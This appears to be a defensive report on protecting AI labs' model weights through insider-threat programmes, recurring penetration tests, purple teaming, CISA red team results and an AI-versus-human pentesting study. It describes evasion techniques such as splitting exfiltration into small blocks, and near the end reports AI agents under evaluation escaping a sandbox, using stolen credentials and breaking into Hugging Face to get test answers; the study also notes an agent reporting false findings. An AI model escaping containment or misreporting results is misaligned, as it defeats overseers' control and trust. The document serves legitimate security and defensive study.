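| Copying increases before a resignation | Downloaded the stolen files less than two weeks before he left | Collecting personal documents |

The innocent explanations matter because thieves are rare among employees. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, one of whom is stealing secrets. A system that catches 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest staff would flag about 30 innocent people, so anyone it flagged would have only about a 3 per cent chance of being the thief. Combining signs makes detection more accurate, but some signs come from building security or the personnel department. The lab has to bring those records together without treating every flagged employee as a suspect.

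Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a formal insider-threat programme from the third of their five levels. The programme includes software that scores unusual behaviour by staff, and data loss prevention, which inspects outgoing files and can block sensitive ones. They also recommend spot checks, screening of recruits and careful procedures when people leave. Labels on sensitive files can help software recognise them, but Ding's new documents show why the software should also compare the files' contents.

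Other methods can uncover a thief whose computer activity looks normal. At the fourth level, the RAND report suggests mandatory holidays and job rotation, since a colleague who takes over someone's work may notice irregularities. It also suggests canary traps, in which a lab plants false details in confidential material. If each person receives slightly different details, the lab can trace a leaked copy to its source, though only after the material is out.

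A foreign intelligence service can also place an operative who passes the screening, does the assigned job and memorises important information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that such people are difficult to detect, even with the government-style vetting they propose for the highest level. Their main defence is to divide secrets so that no employee has access to all of them. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects, and the experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures would be worth the lost productivity.

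## How does a recurring external penetration test work?

A penetration test begins with a written agreement, because breaking into computers without permission is a crime. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* for NIST, the American standards agency. The guide divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and testers still work in roughly this order.

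### One engagement from start to finish

The lab and the testers first agree on a scope and rules of engagement. According to a 2026 column in SC Media, a security news site, these usually list the targets, the off-limits systems, the credentials the testers will receive and the conditions under which they must stop. They also cover what testers do if they find live data and how long they keep evidence. Testers should check that every internet address on the list belongs to the lab, since a typo could direct the attack at someone else's systems.

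The lab also decides whom to tell about the test. If the IT staff know, they can help limit disruption, which makes the test cheaper and safer. In a covert test, only senior managers and a few trusted people know, so the lab also learns whether its defenders notice the intrusion. One of those people must be able to step in before the security team shuts down systems or calls the police. Covert testers have to work slowly to avoid alerts, and Scarfone and colleagues note that they normally use the simplest flaws that get them in. A covert test therefore finds fewer flaws than an open one of the same length.

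The testers then begin reconnaissance. They search public records and websites for staff names, addresses and software, and scan the systems in scope to see which services respond. Next, they compare the software versions with databases of known flaws. A scanner does this quickly, but a person may spot a new or obscure flaw that it misses.

Testers might get in by exploiting one of these flaws, sending a fake login page, or phoning the help desk while posing as an employee who has forgotten a password. This initial access rarely gives them anything valuable, so they search from there for another weakness and use it to gain more privileges.

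Testers record each action and its time so that the lab can distinguish their activity from a real intruder's and undo any changes. They stop once they have shown what an intruder could do. A tester who can open the folder that holds the weights doesn't need to copy them, because copying a dummy file is enough to show that the weights could be stolen.

Each finding gets a severity rating, often on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Each score covers a single flaw, so the report also has to explain where an attacker could combine several moderate flaws in a serious attack. Engineers fix the most severe flaws first and look for the underlying cause, since the same mistake may exist elsewhere. In the retest, testers repeat the original attack. They should also try variations, because a hasty fix may block only the exact method in the report.

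The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which covers tests of financial firms, forbids testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, making uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupting critical services, attacking systems outside the scope or disclosing results without permission. Afterwards, testers must remove their backdoors, shut down the servers from which they controlled the attack, and securely delete any passwords and keys they obtained. Even careful testers sometimes crash a system, which at an AI lab could interrupt a training run. Some tests are therefore better done on a copy of the cluster, although the copy may lack mistakes that have accumulated on the original.

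### Where the testers start

Testers can start with no inside knowledge, with an employee's access, or with the source code. Each starting point suits a different question, and the table compares all three for a 20-day test.

| Starting point | What testers receive | What 20 days can reveal | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, no knowledge | A list of internet addresses | Exposed servers, weak logins, staff who fall for fake emails | Everything behind the first defence that holds |
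| Assumed breach | An employee's account and laptop | Routes from an ordinary account to the weights; whether anyone notices the testers moving | Ways of getting the first account |
| Full access to source code | Code, design documents, engineers to question | Flaws that are hard to see from outside, such as a missing permission check | Mistakes in how staff set up and run the software |

If outside testers spend 15 days of a 20-day test getting in, they have only five left to explore the network. If they never get in, the lab can't tell whether its defences are strong or the testers ran out of time. An assumed breach test starts them inside the network, so they have all 20 days to explore it. This is probably the best choice for a lab that can afford only one test, since a patient attacker will eventually trick someone into giving up a password.

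Source code gives testers the most information, but they can't read all of it. A tester who carefully reviews 2,000 lines a day would cover 40,000 lines in 20 days, or 0.004 per cent of a billion-line codebase. The lab therefore has to choose the most important code for testers to review, such as the service that controls who can access the weights.

When the same people do both an external and an internal test, Scarfone and colleagues recommend doing the external test first. Testers who have already seen the internal network would know things a real outsider would not.

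### Replaying the attack with the defenders

After a covert test, the testers and defenders can go through the attack again together. Security staff call this purple teaming because it brings together a "red team" of attackers and a "blue team" of defenders. It improves detection more than any other part of a test.

For each step of the test, the testers and defenders check whether a sensor recorded it, whether the record led to an alert, and what the analyst did with the alert. If no sensor recorded the step, a new detection rule won't help until the lab collects the missing logs. If the logs exist but nothing raised an alert, the defenders can write a rule while the testers repeat the step. If an analyst closed the alert, she may have needed more information about the account or the job.

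A new rule needs two further checks. The testers repeat the step with a different tool, because a rule that matches only one program's name is easy to avoid. The defenders then run the rule on a month or more of old logs to count the false alerts it would have raised. If there are 3,000, they need to narrow the rule before switching it on.

In the earlier example, a careful intruder could have used the key of the service account eval-runner from one of the account's usual machines and read only a real checkpoint, without triggering any alert. Testers who did this could show the defenders exactly which records they left. The defenders might then write a rule that raises an alert whenever the account reads a checkpoint without a matching test in the scheduler. The intruder would now have to wait for a real test of the right model or create a fake one, which would leave another record.

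The European Commission has made such exercises compulsory for the financial companies it requires to run these tests. Defenders learn about the test when the active phase ends, and the testers deliver their report within four weeks. The defenders write their own report, listing the actions they detected at each step and the matching log entries. Both sides must replay the attack within ten weeks of the active phase ending. They also discuss attacks that the testers could not complete and may try them on live systems.

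Testers and defenders should work together during the covert phase only as a last resort, because doing so reveals the test to the defenders. In one version, called "catch-and-release", the defenders detect the testers and then let them continue. The test can then no longer show whether the defenders would have noticed the next step, but this is better than abandoning the remaining weeks of testing.

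### Why tests recur

A test covers the lab's systems as they are at the time, but engineers keep changing them. If new flaws appear at random times and tests take place at a fixed interval T, the average time between a flaw appearing and the next test is T/2. That is six months with yearly tests and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

The next test may also miss the flaw. If each test has an independent chance p of finding it, the average wait becomes:

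average wait = T × (1/p − 1/2)

| Interval between tests | Each test finds every flaw | Each test finds half |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 18 months |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 4.5 months |
| One month | 2 weeks | 6.5 weeks |

These figures cover only the time until the start of the test that finds the flaw, so the lab must add the time to report and repair it. They may also be too optimistic, because the same testers using the same methods could miss the same flaw every year. Changing firms occasionally reduces that risk, although each new firm must spend days learning how the lab works.

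Testing more often helps little if the lab only splits the same amount of work into shorter tests. Suppose a 40-day annual test finds half of all flaws. If each 10-day block is equally likely to find a given flaw, a 10-day test finds about 16 per cent. Four of these a year would leave a flaw undiscovered for about 17 months on average, compared with 18 for the annual test. Frequent tests are much more useful if they add to the total effort or concentrate on what has changed since the last one. A lab might therefore schedule a short test after it opens a new cluster or changes who can read the weights.

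Because penetration tests are expensive and put live systems at risk, Scarfone and colleagues thought in 2008 that one a year might be enough if the organisation ran regular scans in between. Their advice was for American government agencies in general, and it is harder to defend for a lab that changes its software every day and expects attacks by foreign intelligence services.

"Continuous" testing can mean anything from daily automated scans to a permanent team of human attackers. Automated tools can also map attack paths, the chains of permissions that lead from an ordinary account to something valuable, and check them again whenever a permission changes. SpecterOps, which makes such a tool and was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI in 2025, says a large company may have billions of these paths. The hard part is deciding which to close first. A real intruder's path may not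 be the shortest, because it depends on which credentials are within reach and which machines the defenders monitor.

A permanent team can test a risky change within days, and it gives defenders regular practice investigating realistic attacks. But two full-time testers together work about 440 days a year, 11 times as many as in the annual test above. They also need standing access. Because they regularly trigger alerts, analysts may start to assume that any strange activity is the testers. The lab needs a quick way to check whether it is, such as a log of the testers' actions that only a few managers can see.

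Repairs can become the bottleneck. If testers report ten findings a month and engineers fix six, nearly 50 will be open after a year. At that point, the lab would be safer if it moved some of its testing budget to repairs.

### The model from finance

Banks have the most developed public system for these tests. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, British regulators have used their version, CBEST, since 2014. The European Central Bank maintains a similar framework called TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for many large banks, insurers and exchanges, and the European Commission based the detailed rules on TIBER-EU.

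All three base the attack on intelligence about who might realistically target the company. The company hires an outside threat intelligence provider, which researches the company much as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, exposed servers and revealing posts by employees. The provider also studies the groups likely to attack and proposes scenarios based on their methods. A separate team of testers then carries out the scenarios on live systems and tries to reach agreed goals, called flags.

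| | CBEST | Tests under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months to submit the scope |
| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Testing | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| Closure | About 4 weeks | Testers' report within 4 weeks, replay within 10 |
| Supervisor | The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority | A national authority, or the ECB for the most significant banks |

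A whole CBEST takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) treats three years as the normal interval between TIBER-EU tests because they are so expensive. By the arithmetic above, a new flaw would go untested for 18 months on average, even if the testers never missed one. One commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBESTs limited snapshots and argues that firms should combine them with their own automated tests.

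Testers have a deadline and must obey the law, unlike real attackers, who may prepare for months. If testers get stuck, the company can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that they can test the next defence. The testers record this help in their report. At the end of a CBEST assessment, they also give an opinion on how far they could have got with more time.

Under DORA, the company must test at least three scenarios. One may be speculative, based on a threat the company expects in future. Only a small control team inside the company knows about the test, and everyone involved refers to it by a code name where possible. The testers report to the control team and the supervisor at least once a week.

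Under DORA, the supervisor approves the scope, the intelligence report and the test plan, and the company cannot hire providers that the supervisor considers unqualified. The test has no pass mark, but the company has to submit a repair plan that names the cause of each weakness and the people responsible for fixing it. After a CBEST test, the regulators track the repairs for six to twelve months or longer.

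Both the company and its testers have reasons to make the results look better than they are. The Bank of England expects testers to tell the regulator if a company excludes a weak system from the scope, warns its security team about the test or presses the testers for a more favourable report. The company must also report testers who manipulate the process. AI labs have no comparable scheme, so a tester under such pressure would have no obvious outside authority to tell.

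### Applying it to an AI lab

The ECB allows other sectors to use TIBER-EU, and a lab could adopt most of it voluntarily. The lab's scenarios might involve a criminal group trying to steal the model weights, a researcher bribed by a foreign state, and, for the speculative scenario, an AI agent trying to leave its test environment. The flags would depend on the systems in scope.

| Target | What an intruder could do there | A safe flag for testers |
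|---|---|---|
| Package mirror (the lab's internal copy of outside software) | Spread malicious code to every machine that installs a package | Get a harmless marked package onto a training machine |
| Training cluster | Read other teams' files or tamper with a model in training | Start a job with another team's permissions |
| Model storage | Copy the weights | Send a dummy checkpoint to a server outside the lab |
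| Inference servers | Read weights from memory or customers' prompts | Read a planted file from an account that should have no access |
| Data pipeline | Alter what a model learns | Change a marked record in a test dataset |
| Evaluation sandbox | Use a model's closed test environment to reach other systems | Contact a server that the testers control |

Suppose a lab gives its testers a researcher's account at the start of a quarterly test. On the third day, a tester finds a key in the settings of an evaluation sandbox, which uses it to download packages from the lab's package mirror. The key also allows uploads. With the control team's approval, the tester uploads a harmless package that records the name of any machine that installs it. Two nights later, a training job installs the package. That job's account can read every checkpoint in storage, so the tester opens a dummy checkpoint, saves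 the evidence and stops.

He phones the control team that morning instead of waiting for the report. The exposed key, the upload permission and the job's broad access might each rate as moderate alone, but he rates the finding as critical because together they give anyone with a researcher's account a route to the weights. Engineers cancel the key and remove the package the same day. They later learn the sandbox's builders had copied its permissions from an older system and nobody had reviewed them.

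In the replay, the defenders find that the mirror logged the upload but no detection rule covered it. They write one that raises an alert when anything except the official release system adds a package. On 90 days of old logs, the rule would have fired 12 times, always because of the same forgotten script, which they switch off.

Six weeks after the discovery, the testers return. The old key no longer works, but they find a second sandbox template with a different key that still allows uploads. The new rule raises an alert within minutes, so the detection repair works, but the finding stays open. The engineers then block uploads from all sandboxes and restrict the training account to the checkpoints it needs. A week later, the testers retest and can't get through, so the lab closes the finding. If the lab had accepted the engineers' word after the first repair, the route would have remained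 open.

### Risks from the testers themselves

At the end of a test, the outside firm has a list of the lab's weaknesses and may still hold working credentials. A foreign intelligence service could find that firm easier to break into than the lab, particularly if the firm works for several labs. Each lab can reduce the damage by issuing accounts that expire, keeping the most sensitive evidence on its own machines and cancelling every credential the testers saw. CBEST participants also have to remove names, network addresses and other technical details before sending reports to the regulator.

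DORA's rules are meant to exclude careless or inexperienced firms. External testers need insurance against misconduct and negligence, references from at least five earlier jobs, a manager with five years' experience, and at least two other team members with two years each. A company may use its own staff as testers if the supervisor approves, but it must hire outsiders for at least every third test.

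Conflicts of interest are harder to exclude. The European Commission prohibits threat intelligence staff from helping to defend a company while they assess it, and from selling it other services that might create a conflict. A lab that applied the same principle to its testers would need to examine partnerships such as the one between OpenAI and SpecterOps, which also work together on safety standards for AI in security tools. A firm that uses one lab's model to test another lab could also send details of the second lab's weaknesses to a competitor, so the contract should specify which models the testers may use and where the data goes.

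Testers' own equipment can fail too. In 2026, AI models under evaluation reached real companies' systems, in some cases because an outside evaluator had set up the test environment incorrectly. The column in SC Media argues that a correct scope is little help if the environment doesn't work as both parties believe. It proposes three additions to contracts for testing AI models:

- The evaluator keeps a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, its network access and the targets.
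- The evaluator tells every affected customer about a serious defect in its systems, even if it found the defect during someone else's test.
- A customer can ask whether any of its past runs used the faulty setup.

These suggestions come from one commentator writing about model evaluations, but they would also suit network tests. Suppose a testing firm discovers in September that outsiders have been able to access the server it uses to control attacks since March. An ordinary contract might require the firm to warn a lab only if it knows that someone took that lab's data. Under the proposed terms, the firm would have to tell every lab whose test passed through the server. Each lab could then replace its keys and search its logs for intruders who got in through the testers' access.

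## How much do external tests find, and how much do they miss?

Companies rarely publish penetration test reports, so most of the public evidence comes from a few unusual exercises. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published the most detailed accounts. Its red teams attack real organisations and record how they got in and what the defenders noticed.

### CISA's red team exercises

In four advisories published between 2023 and 2026, the agency described its teams' attacks on five organisations. The teams took over the Windows domain in all five. A domain is the central system that manages accounts and permissions, so someone who controls it can log in to most of an organisation's Windows computers as almost any user.

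| Published | Target | Way in | When the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Large critical infrastructure organisation | Fake meeting invitations | Never, in three months |
| July 2024 | Large federal agency | Unpatched web server; phishing email | Not until the team told them, after five months |
| November 2024 | Critical infrastructure organisation | Backdoor on a web server | After the team reported the way in |
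| August 2026 | Government services organisation | Much the same as at the utility below | Never |
| August 2026 | Water utility | Phishing | Within minutes |

CISA considered the first organisation's security mature. It ran regular penetration tests and spent money fixing what they found. The team found nothing easy to exploit on more than three million internet addresses, so it wrote to seven employees inviting them to a virtual meeting. Two of them downloaded and ran a malicious file. From there the team reached the domain and then computers next to the most sensitive systems. A second login factor kept it out of one of those systems, and it ran out of time to reach another. The earlier tests had probably helped to close the easy ways in from the internet, but nobody noticed the team once it was inside.

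The July 2024 advisory covers a longer exercise called SILENTSHIELD, which CISA designed to resemble a patient attack by a foreign state. The target, a federal agency, received no warning. The team got into one part of the network through a known web server flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. It got into the Windows part with a phishing email and found a former employee's file of administrator passwords there, on an open shared drive. Two of the passwords had not changed in over eight years.

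Defenders had several chances to notice the intrusion. Their EDR software quarantined some of the team's tools, but staff didn't always check its alerts as part of their daily routine. A bug in another tool produced 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the monitoring software did not flag it as unusual. At 8 GB a day, a thief could copy a 1 TB model in about four months. System administrators found traces of the intrusion and investigated for weeks, but they didn't tell the security operations centre, and the team reinstalled its software elsewhere.

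The federal agency was used to catching its own internal red team, whose methods it knew. A new team with different tools got past nearly all its detection rules. When the defenders wrote rules based on one of the new team's programs, they found several similar files but none of the six other remote-control systems the team was using. A lab that hires the same testers every year could end up with defenders who are good at catching only those testers.

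CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a testing team that broke into an organisation through a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. A participant in an earlier programme for reporting flaws had probably left it there. Defenders started looking for intruders only after the team reported the web shell to the organisation. They did well on Linux machines, where they noticed someone using a stolen administrator key at unusual times and, over several weeks, reduced the team's access to four machines. But they missed the team's takeover of the Windows domain about two weeks after the break-in, and the team still reached some of the most sensitive systems.

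### What it takes to get a response

In two of the exercises, the team followed its covert attack with 13 provocations to see whether anyone would react. The table combines a few similar provocations.

| Provocation | Response, February 2023 advisory | Response, November 2024 advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the internal network | None | None reported |
| List all accounts and computers | Stopped; machine isolated | Tool identified; one of the team's web domains blocked for a time |
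| Send out 1 GB of fake sensitive data | None | First attempt probably blocked; second succeeded |
| Connect a workstation to an outside server without encryption | None | Blocked |
| Lock out several administrators | None | Accounts soon reopened, probably automatically |
| Create local administrator accounts | None | Privileges removed automatically; no alert |
| Create a domain administrator account | None | None at first, because the alert was switched off |
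| Use a stolen administrator account to run programs on other machines | None | None |
| Connect a domain controller, which checks logins, to an outside server | None | None |
| Put a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | File removed | File removed |
| Simulate ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

At the first organisation, 10 of the 13 provocations drew no response. The second organisation did better, although software handled several without anyone investigating the cause. For example, removing a well-known malicious file from a domain controller is useful, but its presence there should also have prompted an urgent search for an intruder.

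The 1 GB transfer is especially relevant to model weights. The team's first attempt failed, but it succeeded when it sent the same data in blocks of 100 MB. Hours later, the defenders blocked the team's server and cut off the compromised machine. A limit on the size of each transfer would therefore do little to protect a lab unless software also added up the transfers over time.

Some failures were easy to fix once the test exposed them. The second organisation already had an alert for new domain administrators, but someone had disabled it. When staff turned it back on and the team repeated the action, the alert appeared. A review of the written detection rules might have missed this problem, since the rule itself was fine.

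The 2026 advisory comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the teams attacked two organisations at the same time with nearly identical methods. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the utility isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The team had to continue from an assumed breach, according to GRC Report, and the defenders caught some of that activity too. They later blocked an attempt to reach the network that controls the utility's equipment.

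The other organisation's security centre received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The centre's analysts faced thousands of routine alerts and did not know who had the authority to act. The organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it afterwards, according to Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026).

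WaterISAC attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, not to a larger budget. WaterISAC is a security information service for water companies, so it has some reason to present a utility favourably. Although the utility caught the team on three computers in 20 minutes, it still lost control of its domain, and the team reached every employee's cloud email.

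These five cases can't show how often a typical organisation would fail, because the agency chooses which exercises to publish and four of the five organisations had asked for a test. A leading AI lab may also be better defended than any of them. The cases do show that an attacker who controls the domain can still be kept out of the most sensitive systems. At the first organisation, separate networks and a second login factor kept the team out of those systems for the rest of the test. In SILENTSHIELD, the most sensitive servers that the team entered had no noticeable extra protection.

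### People and AI agents on the same network

A red team usually needs only one good route to its goal, so these exercises provide little evidence about how many flaws a tester finds. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They gave ten security professionals and several AI agents access to the same live network of about 8,000 machines at a large research university. Each professional received a student-level account and was paid $2,000 for about ten hours of work.

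The Stanford-led team also built its own agent, ARTEMIS. One AI model plans the work and assigns tasks to other models, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers tested one version that used GPT-5 and another that used a mixture of models. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted. Testers earned points for the severity of each valid finding and for the technical skill it required.

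| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| Professional 5 | 7 | 7 | 68.4 |
| Professional 3 | 7 | 7 | 65.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Professional 8 | 4 | 4 | 53.0 |
| Professional 9 | 6 | 5 | 48.0 |
| Professional 10 | 6 | 6 | 39.0 |
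| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Professional 6 | 4 | 3 | 26.4 |
| Professional 7 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled in the early stages.

The professionals each made between 3 and 13 valid findings, and all of them found at least one critical flaw. A lab that hires one tester for a short test could therefore get a very different report depending on the tester. The software around a model also affected the results. GPT-5 beat half the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS but only two of them when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

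AI agents submitted more false reports than the professionals did. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 69 (97 per cent) were valid, compared with 15 of 22 (68 per cent) from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a code that normally means success. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

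ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with the mixture of models. Over the ten hours that counted, that was roughly $30 and $66 per valid finding, compared with $290 for the professionals, who were paid a flat fee. The agents' figures leave out the large expense of staff time. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, the university's IT staff monitored the network, and somebody had to check the false reports.

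People and agents missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web browser. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces, so it reported some minor flaws in the device and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers would not load its login page. ARTEMIS connected from the command line and ignored the security warning.

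Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. With enough help, it found each one at least once. This suggests its main difficulty was recognising where to look, not carrying out the attack.

The study has important limits. It covered ten hours of testing, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether defenders would have noticed. The researchers also designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system, and OpenAI supported the work with an unrestricted gift. But the models date from 2025, and current ones would probably find more.

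### Estimating what nobody found

The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them. Nobody can count the flaws they all missed, but we can roughly estimate the number from how much their findings overlap. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

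Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws, another independently finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second tester found 6 of the first tester's 20, or 30 per cent. If she also found 30 per cent of all the flaws, her 15 findings imply a total of 50:

estimated total = (first tester's findings × second tester's findings) / findings in common = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Together the testers found 29 different flaws (20 + 15 − 6), so an estimated 21 remain unseen.

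The estimate is rough because it rests on only six flaws in common. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the total to 47, with a 95 per cent range that runs up to about 68. The true number could be anywhere from the 29 already found to that upper limit.

A larger problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both testers tend to find the easy ones. This increases the overlap and makes it look as if they have found nearly everything.

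For example, a network might have 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, and each tester might have an 80 per cent chance of finding a given easy flaw and a 5 per cent chance of finding a given hard one.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually present | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Found by each tester, on average | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Found by at least one | 19.2 | 7.8 | 27 |

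The formula gives (20 × 20) / 13, or about 31 flaws. The lab would conclude that only 4 remain, but 73 do, and nearly all of those are hard to find. An attacker with more time or skill than the testers could find many of them.

The formula will instead give too high a total if one tester concentrates on the website and the other on the training cluster, because they will find few of the same vulnerabilities. Both testers therefore need to cover the same systems without seeing each other's results.

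The university study shows how small the overlap can be. Professionals 1 and 4 each submitted 13 valid findings, and none of the titles on their two lists clearly refers to the same flaw. The formula would then divide by zero. A method by the statistician Anne Chao works with more than two testers and allows for flaws that differ in difficulty. It gives a minimum for the number unseen:

unseen flaws ≥ (flaws with exactly one finder)² / (2 × flaws with exactly two finders)

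If most flaws were found by only one tester each, testers are still finding new ones and there are probably many more. Grouping the professionals' published findings by title gives about 40 flaws found by one tester and 6 found by two. This implies a minimum of about 130 unseen flaws, on top of the 49 found. Some titles are vague, so the estimate depends heavily on the grouping. If 38 flaws had one finder and 8 had two, the minimum would be about 90. Many of the unseen flaws may be minor, as many of the known ones were.

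There is more direct evidence that the professionals missed a lot. ARTEMIS's confirmed findings include a file server that let anyone log in and, according to ARTEMIS, was hosting malware. None of the professionals listed anything similar.

A lab can also estimate how much its testers miss by planting harmless flaws before a test, such as a dummy key in an old script. If the testers find 7 of 10, they probably find around 70 per cent of flaws like those. The estimate applies to real flaws only if the planted ones are equally hard to find, which is difficult to judge. The lab also has to remove the planted flaws after the test.

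### Whether anybody fixes the findings

Finding a flaw achieves little if nobody fixes it. The security team at the organisation in the November 2024 advisory had warned managers about outdated software on a web server, and the managers had accepted the risk. The team then set up a programme that invited outsiders to report flaws, and one participant broke in through that software, which persuaded the managers to pay for a firewall. But staff left the firewall in monitoring mode, which recorded attacks without blocking them, and nobody properly checked whether it had solved the problem. CISA's red team then used the same flaw.

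A proper retest would have exposed the mistake. The organisation had already received at least two warnings before the red team arrived, so better testers would not have helped much.

Repairs can also be slow when everyone agrees they are necessary. In SILENTSHIELD, the federal agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch after the team told it about the vulnerable web server. It also did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers, though doing so would have revealed the intrusion. About two weeks after the team got in, someone added working attack code for the flaw to a popular hacking tool, so even an unskilled attacker could have exploited it.

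The same agency did much more after three months of regular meetings with the team. CISA reported that the agency removed over 30 per cent of its service accounts as unnecessary, changed most of the remaining passwords, rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch and introduced new checks on outgoing traffic. In the university study, Lin and colleagues worked directly with the IT staff, who fixed every flaw before the paper came out. Both examples suggest that organisations are more likely to fix flaws if the testers stay involved.

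The Bank of England publishes summaries of its CBEST tests of British financial firms, and similar weaknesses recur in the recent ones: weak passwords, overly broad permissions, badly configured or unpatched systems, gaps in monitoring, and staff whom testers could deceive. This suggests that firms often wait for their own test to find problems that the regulator has already described publicly. It does not prove that individual firms ignore their test reports, because different firms take part each year.

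Figures on repair rates mostly come from companies that sell testing. Cobalt, an American penetration testing firm, reported in 2025 that its customers had fixed 48 per cent of all findings and 69 per cent of serious ones. Cobalt benefits if companies conclude they need more testing and follow-up, and its customers may not be typical. Some unfixed findings may be minor flaws that a company has sensibly decided to accept.

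The share of flaws a lab removes is the share its testers find multiplied by the share of those it fixes. If testers find 29 of 50 flaws and the lab fixes 48 per cent of those, it removes about 14 and leaves 36. If it fixed 90 per cent of the 29, it would remove about 26, which is more than the 24 it would remove if its testers found all 50 and it still fixed only 48 per cent.

### What a clean report is worth

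A clean report means that the testers, using their methods, did not find a serious flaw in the systems they were allowed to attack during the test. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to find one if one existed. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an intruder could get from an ordinary account to the model weights. It hires testers, who find no such route.

| Chance that the testers would find an existing route | Chance that a route exists after a clean report |
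|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

The test provides very little evidence in the first row. In the last row it provides good evidence, but only about the kinds of attack in scope and only until the lab changes its systems. The lab should ask how many days the testers spent on each system, what they tried and what stopped them, because a clean report without this information could belong in any row.

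A report with many findings can be more encouraging than a clean one if the lab fixes them, because it shows that the testers could find problems. The report is also more informative about the defenders if they have to state what they noticed. The organisation in the 2023 advisory had a strong perimeter and a record of acting on test results, but it needed a covert exercise to learn that it could not detect an intruder inside that perimeter.

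Supporters of penetration testing reply that a test is meant to make attacks harder, which doesn't require finding every flaw, and that nobody competent treats it as a certificate of safety. CISA's exercises partly support this view. The 2023 team resorted to phishing because it could find no easy way in from the internet, and it could not crack any of the passwords for 610 service accounts. CISA said the strong passwords had slowed the team down early on. In the exercise described in the November 2024 advisory, the organisation's defenders forced the team to spend considerable time rebuilding its access.

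An attacker's cost depends on the cheapest route still open, not on how many the lab has closed. If three routes to the model weights would cost $50,000, $60,000 and $2 million, closing the first raises the attacker's cost to only $60,000, while closing the first two raises it to $2 million. If the testers missed a fourth route that costs $20,000, closing the others doesn't raise the cost for an attacker who finds it.

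AI agents also make it cheaper for attackers to find flaws. The $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to amateurs would buy about 55 hours of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS. A lab benefits from running such an agent on its own network first, because people who could not find the same flaws themselves can now find them with the agent. Fixing those flaws protects mainly against low-budget attacks, since a state-backed group can pay for the agent, skilled people to direct it and months of further work.

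Making an attack harder slows an intruder down, but the lab still has to catch the intruder in that time. A lab can measure both the delay and the detection by recording how many days each testing team needs to get from an ordinary account to a dummy checkpoint, and on which day the defenders notice. If one team takes 3 days and an equally skilled team takes 15 a year later, the attack has probably become harder. But if the defenders notice neither team, the extra difficulty would only delay a patient intruder by 12 days.

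## What happened when AI companies were broken into?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so outsiders can compare what their systems recorded with what their staff did about it. No person directed the attack, and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, not steal model weights. But they used stolen credentials, gained privileges and moved between machines much as a human intruder would, which gave defenders similar chances to notice them.

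### OpenAI's alarms and decisions

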